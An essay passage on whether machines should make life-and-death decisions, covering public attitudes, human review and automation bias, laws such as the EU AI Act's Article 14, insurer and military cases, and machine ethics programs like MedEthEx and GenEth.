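| Makes decisions about launching conventional bombs or missiles | 1.34 | 97% | 64% | 64% |
| Performs surgery with no doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 63% | 49% |
| Flies passenger planes with no pilot on board | 1.94 | 93% | 58% | 51% |
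| Drives a car with no human on board | 3.43 | 94% | 28% | 38% |
| Makes decisions about one's own treatment options | 3.73 | 77% | 26% | 24% |
| Triages patients in emergency departments | 3.75 | 68% | 38% | 46% |

The two weapons ranked last among the 100 uses. Triage, which can also determine who lives, scored close to the neutral point of 4. Nobody asked about withdrawing life support, so placing it between triage and the robot surgeon would be a guess.

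Fear of accidents can't explain the whole pattern, because people thought the driverless car almost as risky as the missiles and yet rated it two points higher. Eriksson and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts the rating of 40 uses by organisations from the share of people who ticked each quality:

rating = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × reduces accountability

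For conventional weapons, the equation gives a rating of 1.36, close to the actual 1.34. If nobody considered the weapons risky and all else stayed the same, it would give 2.95, still on the unacceptable side. If people instead stopped worrying about accountability, it would give only 2.00. These estimates shouldn't be relied on too heavily, because the equation describes how ratings vary between different uses, and people who came to think the weapons safe would probably also find them more beneficial. But the estimates fit Bigman and Gray's finding that good results don't remove the aversion, and they suggest that closing the responsibility gap wouldn't make autonomous weapons popular.

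The aversion may still fade as people get used to AI. People with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable in general, although the correlation was modest (0.22) and people who already like AI may use it more. Familiarity has weakened other objections to things that seemed unnatural. Many people found test-tube babies disturbing in 1978, but few now think the babies' parents did anything wrong.

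For that reason, aversion is weak evidence that machine decisions are wrong. Participants may have noticed something that the philosophers are struggling to state as an argument, or they may be reacting to films about robots, and researchers can't tell which from a rating of 1 to 7. Aversion is better evidence of what would happen if an institution ignored it. Families who believe that a computer decides when to stop treatment may distrust everything else the hospital tells them.

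The aversion also matters more directly in medicine than in war. An enemy soldier's opinion of autonomous weapons has no bearing on whether it is lawful to use them on him, but doctors deciding on a patient's treatment have to take her wishes into account, including her wishes about machines. If the woman on the ventilator hated the idea of a computer deciding her fate, that is a reason against letting it, whether or not she could have defended her view.

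## The view that machines should advise and people decide

Most hospitals and lawmakers prefer that the machine advise and a person decide. This is a compromise between Moor, who would let a computer decide wherever it does the job best, and the critics, who would never let it decide. The woman on the ventilator would stay on it until a doctor ordered it stopped.

This compromise is attractive because the doctors get the prediction, someone who has met the family applies the values, and a named person is responsible for the order if it turns out to be wrong. But it assumes that the doctor makes up her own mind. If she signs whatever the software recommends, the hospital has in practice handed the decision to the software. The compromise therefore depends on how people behave once a machine has given them an answer, which researchers can test.

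### Friedman and Kahn on a program for ending treatment

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn gave an early statement of the view in *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992), which Weckert (2007) reprinted in *Computer Ethics*. Their main example was APACHE, an intensive-care program that estimates how ill a patient is from physiological measurements and medical history. They discussed it as a tool for determining when to withdraw life support, although no hospital had yet used it that way.

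Friedman and Kahn held that only a being with intentions can be morally responsible, and that no computer people could then conceive of had any. They relied on John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by matching symbols using a rule book. His answers make sense, but he doesn't understand them. If computers are like this man, only people can be responsible for what happens when they use one. Users can lose sight of this when a badly designed system reduces them to mechanical roles in which they no longer feel that they are acting, or when it seems to have intentions, so that they blame the computer.

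If a closed-loop APACHE stopped the ventilator, the family would see what looked like a purposeful decision maker, and the staff could numb themselves to the fact that someone's life was ending. Some of APACHE's developers also opposed this use. They wrote that computer predictions "should never dictate clinical decisions", because doctors often have to consider much more than physiological data.

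Friedman and Kahn thought that keeping the program advisory might not be enough. If it performs well for years, the staff come to trust it, its recommendations gain authority, and following them becomes normal practice. An experienced doctor who disagrees then has to challenge her profession as well as the program. The hospital now has a closed-loop system in effect, although nobody has changed the program or decided to delegate decisions to it.

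This part of their argument doesn't depend on Searle's claim that computers can't have intentions. Even if they could, it would still be bad for a hospital to slide into delegating decisions to them without noticing. Friedman and Kahn predicted that this would happen, but they had no data to test the prediction. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, made the same prediction about APACHE. To describe the psychological part, she called an interface that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do a "moral buffer".

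Friedman and Kahn recommended involving future users in designing the system and not making software seem human. They described a simulated nuclear accident in which operators had an expert system to help them. The operators had been taught its limits but still expected it to know about the cooling failure without being told, as a competent colleague would. Language models produce first-person conversation and apologies for their mistakes, which is close to the opposite of what Friedman and Kahn recommended.

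### Ladd and Kuflik on taking back control

The philosopher John Ladd was willing to give computers control of some things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his 1989 article, he thought computers were better suited to fast, accurate work over long unbroken periods, and people to situations that are prone to surprises and accidents and require judgement. He insisted that people keep the ability to intervene and take back control wherever a computer error might be disastrous.

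That leaves open how often they should use it. Kuflik, in *Computers in control* (1999), asked how much of a job responsible people can responsibly hand to a computer without keeping oversight for themselves. His answer was that they can hand over a great deal of the job, but never the oversight. He then separated several powers that "human control" might mean:

- People may override the computer whenever they think they know better.
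- They may override it only in well-defined emergencies.
- They may leave individual decisions alone, but review the computer's record from time to time and remove it if the record is bad.

Kuflik thought it might well be wrong for a pilot to overrule a reliable autopilot in the belief that this would save 5% on fuel. But if the autopilot is flying the plane into a mountain, the pilot must take over, even though the computer is usually right. A computer can be more reliable than people overall but less reliable in situations that people can easily recognise. Even where an emergency override would do more harm than good, Kuflik insisted on the periodic review. He compared this to a patient who may follow a good doctor's advice for years without checking it, but is still ready to leave if the doctor turns up drunk.

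This makes Kuflik's view largely compatible with that of Moor, who imagined cars that became more dangerous when passengers could take over the driving. Kuflik could accept a car without a steering wheel as long as somebody could take the whole fleet off the road.

His scheme fits aircraft better than ventilators. Everyone in the cockpit can see that something is wrong when a plane is heading for a mountain, but a doctor can't tell a mistaken 95% from a correct one just by looking at it, so an emergency override is of little use. The periodic review would miss the mistake too, because stopping treatment makes the prediction come true and the record then counts it as correct. To catch a mistaken prognosis, a doctor therefore has to examine each patient and form her own view, which is much more work than standing by to override the machine. *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical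 Decision Support* gives another reason to judge case by case, since patients differ in what they want and the trade-offs have to fit the individual.

### Laws that require a person

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act adopts the compromise for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a text that includes the amendments of July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice when something is wrong, disregard or reverse any output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

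These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, have a later deadline, and according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the main obligations should apply in full by 2 August 2028. Software that advised on withdrawing life support would probably count as a medical device and have the later deadline.

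The strictest part of Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. This rule applies only to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, and has exceptions for policing and border control. The article has no similar requirement for medical prognoses.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they criticise its approach. The law requires awareness of the bias but doesn't regulate the bias itself. It also places this duty on the company that develops the system, although the causes include motivation and workplace organisation, which the hospital largely controls. The hospital has a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary skills. Enforcement would also be hard, because proving that an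 overseer relied too much on the machine would often require knowing the correct decision. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now in preparation should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

An older rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, has since 2018 given people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for instance where the person has given explicit consent, but even then she can demand that a human review the case. A company could try to escape the rule by having an employee click "approve", so European data protection authorities have said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA,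 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives it draws strongly on it. The judges in effect accepted Friedman and Kahn's point that advice can become a decision through the way people use it.

In the United States, the most specific laws concern health insurance. When a patient can't pay for treatment, an insurer's refusal to cover it may have a similar result to withdrawing it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI but requires a physician or another qualified professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. The decision must also take the patient's own history into account and not rest only on data about groups. Other states followed in 2025. Texas barred automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Arizona passed a law requiring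 a medical director, from July 2026, to review each denial personally and exercise independent judgement. Maryland and Nebraska passed related laws.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that the law was already deeply involved in whether people stay in such systems, often in problematic ways. They warn that policymakers worried about an algorithm's failings may fall into the trap of adding a person, as though the person's strengths would simply cancel out the machine's weaknesses. California's law, for example, requires a physician but does not say how long the physician must spend on a case.

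### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People follow a machine's incorrect advice, or they overlook a problem because the machine didn't alert them to it. Cummings describes an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) in which participants had to watch a set of gauges while performing a tracking task. An automated aid sometimes gave incorrect directions. Participants could have checked the gauges, which contradicted the incorrect directions, but 39 of 40 followed at least some of them.

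For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had 558 participants play the part of drone operators. The researchers first showed them what drone strikes do to civilians, including children, so that they would take the task seriously. The participants then saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol that marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. They saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which it showed. A robot then gave its opinion, and the participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

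The robot's opinions were random, but most participants changed their minds when it disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected by chance. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. Participants trusted a more humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one, which modestly supports Friedman and Kahn's advice about design.

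These participants were arguably right to take a second opinion seriously, since they had seen the image only for a moment and weren't sure. Specialists who can study the evidence for as long as they like are harder to defend in this way. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, some with predictions from a deliberately biased model.

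In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues randomly split 44 physicians in Pakistan into two groups. All of them had taken a 20-hour course in using AI. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For one group, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The table compares the results of the four experiments.

| Experiment | Who decided | Comparison | With unreliable advice |
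|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Volunteers | About 70% before advice | About 50% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 80% with correct advice | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 82% with correct advice | About 45% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians | 73% with no advice | 62% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Physicians with AI training | 85% with error-free advice | 73% |

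The percentages aren't directly comparable, since the tasks differ and the last row mixes cases with good and bad advice. But bad advice lowered accuracy every time. Experience helped a good deal, although even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the advice was wrong. The physicians had taken a course on AI, and bad advice still lowered their accuracy. In Jabbour's experiment, showing clinicians images that highlighted the basis of the biased model's prediction raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could have been chance. These results count against Article 14's assumption that awareness and interpretation tools will enable people to resist bad advice.

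These experiments exaggerate the danger in one respect, because real software that was wrong half the time would not stay in use for long. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone, but by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. They did much better than people without AI, by 0.64 standard deviations. So a hospital that now relies on doctors alone would probably gain from giving them good software, but it shouldn't expect the doctors to catch most of the software's mistakes.

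### When a reviewer improves the result

Whether a review is worth having depends on more than how many errors it catches. Suppose that a share *e* of the software's recommendations are wrong. A reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, but also overturns a share *w* of the right ones. The review prevents more errors than it creates only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

As an illustration only, if a machine made 100 recommendations to stop treatment and five were wrong, a reviewer who performed like the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study would catch about two of the five errors. She would also refuse about 17 of the 95 correct recommendations. If we only count errors, the hospital would do better without her, because it would make five errors instead of about 20.

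But wrongly stopping treatment is worse than wrongly continuing it. If the doctor wrongly continues, the patient may suffer for a few more days, and the doctor can reconsider tomorrow. A patient who dies because someone wrongly stopped treatment has lost whatever life she had left. Plenty of people would accept 17 delays to prevent two such deaths, though a family watching a relative suffer might not. A second judgement that can only delay an irreversible act is worth having even if it is worse than the first, and this is a better defence of the compromise than the claim that people make fewer mistakes.

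As software improves, *e* in the formula shrinks, so the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and may pay less attention because she so rarely finds one. Goodger, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, summarises a paper which concludes from this complacency that, with some special exceptions, nobody should use such tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people. This rule is sensible for prediction, since the software must work well even if the reviewer stops paying attention, but it is hard to apply to value judgements, which lack clear standards.

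### Trials with real patients

Some advisory systems work well. In Sweden's MASAI trial, about 106,000 women had mammograms. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave every image a risk score, and usually only one radiologist read those with low scores. The radiologists could also see areas the software had marked as suspicious, but people made every decision to recall a woman for further tests. In 2025 Kristina Lång's team reported that screening detected 6.4 cancers per thousand women in the AI group, against 5.0 in the control group. The AI group also required 44% less reading work and had almost the same rate of false alarms. The team's more important result, reported in early 2026, was that cancers appearing between screenings, which include those the readers missed, were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per thousand women, against 1.76).

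In Nairobi, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that checked clinicians' work at 15 primary care clinics run by Penda Health. The clinician wrote down her findings and plans, and the software interrupted her only if it found a possible problem. She was free to ignore it. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to physicians who rated a sample of the records. OpenAI, which made the model, took part in the study, so independent replication would be welcome. Because the clinician decided before the software reviewed her work, its answer couldn't shape her first impression.

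Neither trial involved decisions to let a patient die, and both tools mostly pushed people to do more for the patient, such as ordering another test or trying a different drug. Their success doesn't show what would happen if a tool recommended stopping treatment.

Doctors who get used to reading survival chances off a screen may lose the ability to notice that a number is wrong. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths that can become cancerous. The share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the workload may have changed. But the decline is what Kuflik feared in 1999, when he warned that people who lose touch with the experience on which a program was built will magnify their own fallibility.

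### Insurers and the time a denial takes

Outside research settings, the people who check a machine's output often have very little time. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on a system at the insurer Cigna that flagged claims in which the diagnosis didn't match a list of approved tests and treatments. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

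Cigna replied that the system was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it helped to pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive tests. It also said that nobody went without care, because the reviews happened after treatment. If so, these were not life-and-death decisions. But in its reply Cigna didn't explain what a doctor contributes in 1.2 seconds. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit by Cigna members to go ahead.

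UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need nursing-home care after leaving hospital. The families of two men who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, claiming that it relied on the algorithm to cut off payment and overrode the men's own doctors. They alleged an error rate of 90%, because patients who appealed won about nine times out of ten. But by the families' own account only about 0.2% of patients appealed, presumably those with the strongest cases, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often the algorithm was wrong overall.

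In 2023 the health news site STAT reported, from documents and interviews with employees, that naviHealth's managers wanted patients' stays to be within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted, and that employees who strayed from that target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth denied that the tool, nH Predict, made coverage decisions. It said the tool was a guide that helped staff and families plan care, and that physicians made the decisions according to Medicare's criteria.

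In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The contract claim survived because the insurer's own documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The ruling did not decide whether the accusations were true. If the families win on this point, a company that promises that a person will decide can break that promise by letting its staff defer too much to a machine.

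### Approving targets in seconds

Armies give the same assurance that a person decides. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings reports that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and that the system went ahead if they did nothing. Cummings adds that they lacked training in this complex system and that its displays were confusing and often wrong.

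In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham wrote in +972 Magazine and Local Call that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that the army had approved the system for general use after checking a sample of its output and finding it right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

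The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, and that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions set by international law and the military's own rules.

The two accounts disagree about what an analyst did between receiving a name and approving it, and outsiders cannot check either because the records are secret. If the officers are right, the check could catch a woman the system had mistaken for a man, but hardly a policeman or aid worker it had mistaken for a fighter. At an error rate of 10%, 37,000 names would include about 3,700 people who didn't belong on the list. Wood and colleagues note a wider concern that military decision support may increase harm to civilians,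 partly because of automation bias. The negotiations in Geneva about human control of weapons will achieve little if a 20-second check counts as human control.

### What a reviewer needs

Requiring a person evidently doesn't guarantee a judgement. The same evidence gives some idea of what would.

Time is the most obvious requirement. Nobody can assess a patient in 1.2 seconds or a suspected fighter in 20. But time isn't enough, since Dratsch's radiologists were not rushed and still followed wrong advice.

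They also need information that doesn't come from the machine. The Swedish radiologists had the image itself and could look for a tumour where the software had marked nothing. A doctor who sees only a risk score has nothing to compare it with. It may help if she records her own judgement before she sees the score. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance, and those who first recorded a provisional judgement agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The procedure didn't make them better at telling when to disagree. It may still be worthwhile for decisions to stop life support because, as noted earlier, mistakenly refusing to stop usually causes only a delay.

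The reviewer must have the authority to reject the machine's recommendation and be able to do so without penalty or extra work. The account of naviHealth shows how a company can grant this authority on paper and remove it in practice through performance targets. A hospital might do the same more gently, for example by asking a doctor to write a justification only when she disagrees with the software. At the end of a long shift, she would have a strong reason to agree so that she could avoid the extra writing.

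Finally, she should expect to explain her decision, whichever way it goes. Cummings describes a later experiment in which Skitka and colleagues (2000) told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results. These participants made fewer of both kinds of automation error and performed better overall. Cummings also recommends involving as few people as possible, since people tend to make less effort when they share a task with a group. This advice partly conflicts with the EU's rule that two people must confirm an identification, though two people who work separately, as that rule requires, are less likely to leave the job to each other.

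Human review can also lead to unfair blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little real control over it. Adding a human reviewer, which people often propose as a way to close the responsibility gap, makes the problem worse if that reviewer has only twenty seconds to decide and a target to meet. The reviewer is then blamed unfairly, which is worse than having nobody to blame.

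The hospital is well placed to meet these conditions in the woman's case. It has had nine days, and could take another. A named doctor could examine her, talk to her family and write down a prognosis before opening the software. Someone else could count how often doctors refuse the software's recommendations, and a rate near zero would be a reason to investigate, however good the software is. The hospital could also add old cases to the doctors' training, with known outcomes and deliberately false scores, to find out whether they notice. All of this takes time that the software was supposed to save. A hospital that bought it for better predictions may find that acceptable, but one that bought it to need fewer doctors would be under constant pressure to shorten the review until it was only a signature.

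## Whether machines should carry ethical principles of their own

When a doctor has only seconds to approve a software recommendation, the decision mostly reflects the values already in the software. Many machine ethicists conclude that engineers should deliberately give the software good principles to apply. Critics think hospitals need safe machines and competent staff, and that principles inside the machine would add risks without solving any problem that ordinary engineering can't.

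### When nobody foresaw the situation

In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) thought the ethical problems of complex systems would often be beyond their designers' understanding. Engineers had mostly dealt with such problems by blocking unacceptable actions in advance, which often restricted the machine more than necessary.

Suppose the ventilator software has a rule against stopping treatment if the family objects. The patient's husband asks the doctors to stop, but a brother she hasn't spoken to for twenty years phones to object. The rule's author never thought about divided families. A machine that could apply the principle "do what the patient would have wanted" would at least have a starting point for deciding whether to stop treatment.

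Anderson and Anderson also valued principles because a principle can be used to justify an action. If a machine has learned its principle from cases, it can show which clause it used and which cases that clause was derived from. In Moor's terms, the Andersons wanted an explicit ethical agent.

The philosopher Fabio Fossa made a related argument in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which eight authors each answered the field's critics. Fossa argued that if a task takes moral judgement when a person does it, fully automating the task hands that judgement to the machine. People can forbid the automation, ignore the moral side of the task, or build a machine that takes it into account. He preferred the last option for driverless cars. A ventilator program that acts alone on a 95% threshold is an example of ignoring the moral side.

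All this assumes that somebody can turn moral considerations into something a computer can work with. The best-known attempt to do so is medical.

### From adding up pleasure to weighing duties

The Andersons and Chris Armen began with a program called JEREMY, which they describe in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). It implements Jeremy Bentham's form of utilitarianism, in which the right action is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus displeasure. For each person an action would affect, the user rates how pleasant the result would be, from +2 to −2, and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for everyone and recommends the action with the highest total.

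The arithmetic is easy, but a well-known objection to the theory is that it can permit killing one person to save others. Suppose a surgeon could kill one patient and use his organs to save five. If living counts as +2, dying as −2 and every outcome is very likely (0.8), killing him scores 5 × 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 = 6.4. Leaving him alone scores −6.4, so JEREMY would recommend the killing. Anderson and colleagues rejected the theory for this reason.

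Anderson and colleagues turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought people have several duties, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross listed seven, including keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. He offered no method beyond intuition for deciding between conflicting duties, and Anderson and colleagues feared this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. They wanted a computer to find a method by studying cases in which ethicists already agreed.

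### The MedEthEx program

MedEthEx applies this idea to one medical dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient has refused it. Nobody may force the treatment on him, but she must decide whether to accept his refusal as final or try again to change his mind.

The program uses three of the four principles of biomedical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed: avoiding harm (nonmaleficence), doing good (beneficence) and respecting autonomy. It leaves out the fourth, justice. The user scores each of the two actions on each principle.

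| Score | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Probably prevents severe harm | Probably improves quality of life significantly | Follows the patient's wishes and considers them fully autonomous |
| +1 | Probably prevents some harm | Probably improves it somewhat | Follows the patient's wishes but doubts that they are fully autonomous |
| 0 | Neither causes nor prevents harm | Neither action improves it | Not used |
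| −1 | Probably causes some preventable harm | Gives up some improvement | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | Probably causes severe preventable harm | Gives up a significant improvement | Not used |

Three levels of harm at stake, three levels of benefit, and two kinds of refusal (fully autonomous or not) make 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues gave the program the answers to four of them, based on the judgements of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and the ethicist on their team. The scores below are in the order harm, good, autonomy.

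| The refusal | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| A man with a passing virus refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours about it | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
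| A depressed man refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

MedEthEx learns from these cases in three steps.

1. It subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. The antibiotic case gives −4, −4, +3, which means that accepting is much worse for harm and benefit but better for autonomy.
2. It reverses each pair to get an example of a wrong answer, here +4, +4, −3.
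3. It begins with the absurdly permissive rule that every action is better than every other. It then narrows the rule until it covers all four right answers and none of the wrong ones.

The technique is inductive logic programming, which produces a rule that people can read. Let *H*, *G* and *A* stand for one action's advantage over the other in avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Leaving out conditions that are always true, MedEthEx prefers the first action if at least one of these lines holds:

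- *A* ≥ 3
- *H* ≥ −1, *G* ≥ −3 and *A* ≥ −1
- *H* ≥ 1 and *A* ≥ −2
- *G* ≥ 3 and *A* ≥ −2

The rule is that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any preventable harm or give up a significant benefit. Under this rule, the worker would accept all nine fully autonomous refusals and challenge seven of the other nine. Ethicists also accepted the rule's answers in the 14 cases the program had not been given.

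### One refusal with two different reasons

The man who refuses the antibiotic will probably die without it. Comparing "accept" with "try again" in his case gives *H* = −4, *G* = −4 and *A* = 3. These scores satisfy the first line of the rule, so accepting his refusal is better. The program also checks the opposite comparison, where *H* = 4, *G* = 4 and *A* = −3. Those scores satisfy none of the four lines, so the answer stands and the health worker should let him refuse.

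Now suppose he has no religious objection and refuses because a neighbour told him the drug is poisonous. Since his decision rests on false information, accepting it scores only +1 for autonomy. Comparing "accept" with "try again" now gives *H* = −4, *G* = −4 and *A* = 2, which satisfies none of the lines. Reversing the comparison gives *H* = 4, *G* = 4 and *A* = −2, which satisfies the third and fourth lines, so she should try again to persuade him.

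The infection, the drug and the risk of death are the same in both cases. The recommendation depends on a single point on the autonomy scale, which the user has to supply. According to Anderson and colleagues, a decision is fully autonomous only if the patient understands his situation and the consequences of refusing, is not forced by external pressures such as family or lack of money, and is not choosing under the distorting influence of internal factors such as pain, medication or irrational fear. Judging whether a patient meets these conditions might take a psychiatrist an afternoon. MedEthEx asks questions to help the user choose the scores, but it can't determine whether a patient who cites his religion is acting on a settled conviction or using it as an excuse because he is afraid.

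The program leaves most of the difficult judgments to people. It is still useful because it always gives the same answer to the same scores and requires the doctor to state which duty she thinks the refusal violates.

The Andersons later put the same rule into EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could cause and how many hours it would take for that harm to occur. EthEl then works out by itself when a reminder is justified and when a refusal has become serious enough to contact the doctor. The rule had previously only advised people, but in EthEl it started actions, though fairly mild ones.

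### How a learned rule handles a new case

The builders wanted principles for situations nobody had foreseen, so the important test is how a learned rule behaves outside its training cases. MedEthEx doesn't really provide that test, because its domain has only 18 cases in total.

A later program, GenEth, works in any field where ethicists can supply examples. Anderson and Anderson used six cases to illustrate how a car might learn when to take control from its driver. For example, it should take over if he wanders out of his lane for no reason, but not if he is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. Under the resulting rule, one action is preferable to another if it is better at keeping the car in its lane or at preventing imminent harm to people.

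Suppose staying in the lane would kill a child and leaving it would save her. The first of these clauses implies that staying is better than leaving, and the second implies the opposite. The rule therefore contradicts itself on a case that any driver could solve, even though it fits all six training cases.

Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that six cases were too few to cover everything an assisted driving system might do, and expected more cases to refine the rule. Adding the case of the child would repair it, but an ethicist could do that only after someone had thought of the case, and the builders' argument was about cases nobody has thought of. A principle gives the machine an answer in a new situation, which a list of prohibitions may not, but people can't assume the answer is good.

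### Where ethicists do not agree

The Andersons held that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists currently have no consensus. A program that learns from agreed answers can't learn where there are none. In a paper by Poulsen and colleagues, they recommended keeping people in the loop for such cases. They expected this limit to matter little in practice, because they thought people would agree more easily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other.

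This limit matters for withdrawal of life support. MedEthEx's autonomy scale requires the patient to have expressed a wish, but the woman on the ventilator is unconscious and isn't refusing anything, so the program's dilemma doesn't fit her case. If she were awake, understood her situation and asked the doctors to stop, most ethicists and the AMA would agree that they should. MedEthEx would give the same answer, because its rule treats a fully autonomous refusal as final.

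Many ethicists would agree in general that a surrogate should choose as the patient would have chosen. They agree less about what to do if her instructions are vague, if her husband and daughter remember different conversations, or if she would survive with severe brain damage and nobody knows how she would feel about it. The Andersons would limit machines to decisions on which ethicists agree, which rules out these cases. But a hospital would most want help with them, since it has little need for a machine's advice where everyone agrees.

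MedEthEx leaves out the duty of justice, which is the relevant duty when a hospital has too few ventilators. Anderson and colleagues planned to add it and find out how far bioethicists agreed. Other researchers have instead trained models on the public's views, for example about who should receive a donated organ, but that approach relies on a public vote rather than agreement among experts.

Someone also has to decide whose consensus counts. The Vatican and the AMA both employ serious ethicists, and they disagree about how much right a patient has to decide whether to go on living. Consensus also changes over time. Anderson and colleagues note that medicine shifted fairly recently from a paternalistic model to an emphasis on patient autonomy. A program that had learned from the consensus of the 1950s might well have recommended that doctors keep pressing the man who refused the antibiotic,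 and labeled this the ethically correct action.

Finally, a machine needs a way to recognise disputed cases. MedEthEx is designed to learn the least specific rule that fits its examples, so the rule also covers cases nobody has checked, and the program treats its answers there as right until someone enters a counterexample. The people who run such a program would have to keep it from deciding disputed cases themselves.

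### Whether machines need principles at all

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) made the most thorough attack on the project in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They examined the reasons machine ethicists had given for building artificial moral agents, found every one inadequate, and asked machine ethicists for better ones.

One reason given for building machines with ethical principles of their own is that such machines are inevitable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Nobody expects a therapy dog in a care home to reason about ethics, for example. They also described Corti, software that analyzes emergency calls and estimates for the operator how likely the caller is to be having a heart attack. Lives depend on these calls, but the operator still decides what to do.

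Several supporters accepted part of this objection. In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons said they had meant that autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically are inevitable. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who had built simple ethical robots himself, agreed with the critics that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable, and pointed out that only a few laboratory prototypes existed. Fossa replied that Corti is a poor example because it isn't autonomous. If the emergency service replaced its operators with software, that software would have a moral role.

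Fossa is right about this, and his point also applies to the ventilator. A hospital that lets software act alone has given it a moral role, even if no one wrote a principle into it. But his argument applies only once a hospital has decided to automate, and the hospital can decide not to.

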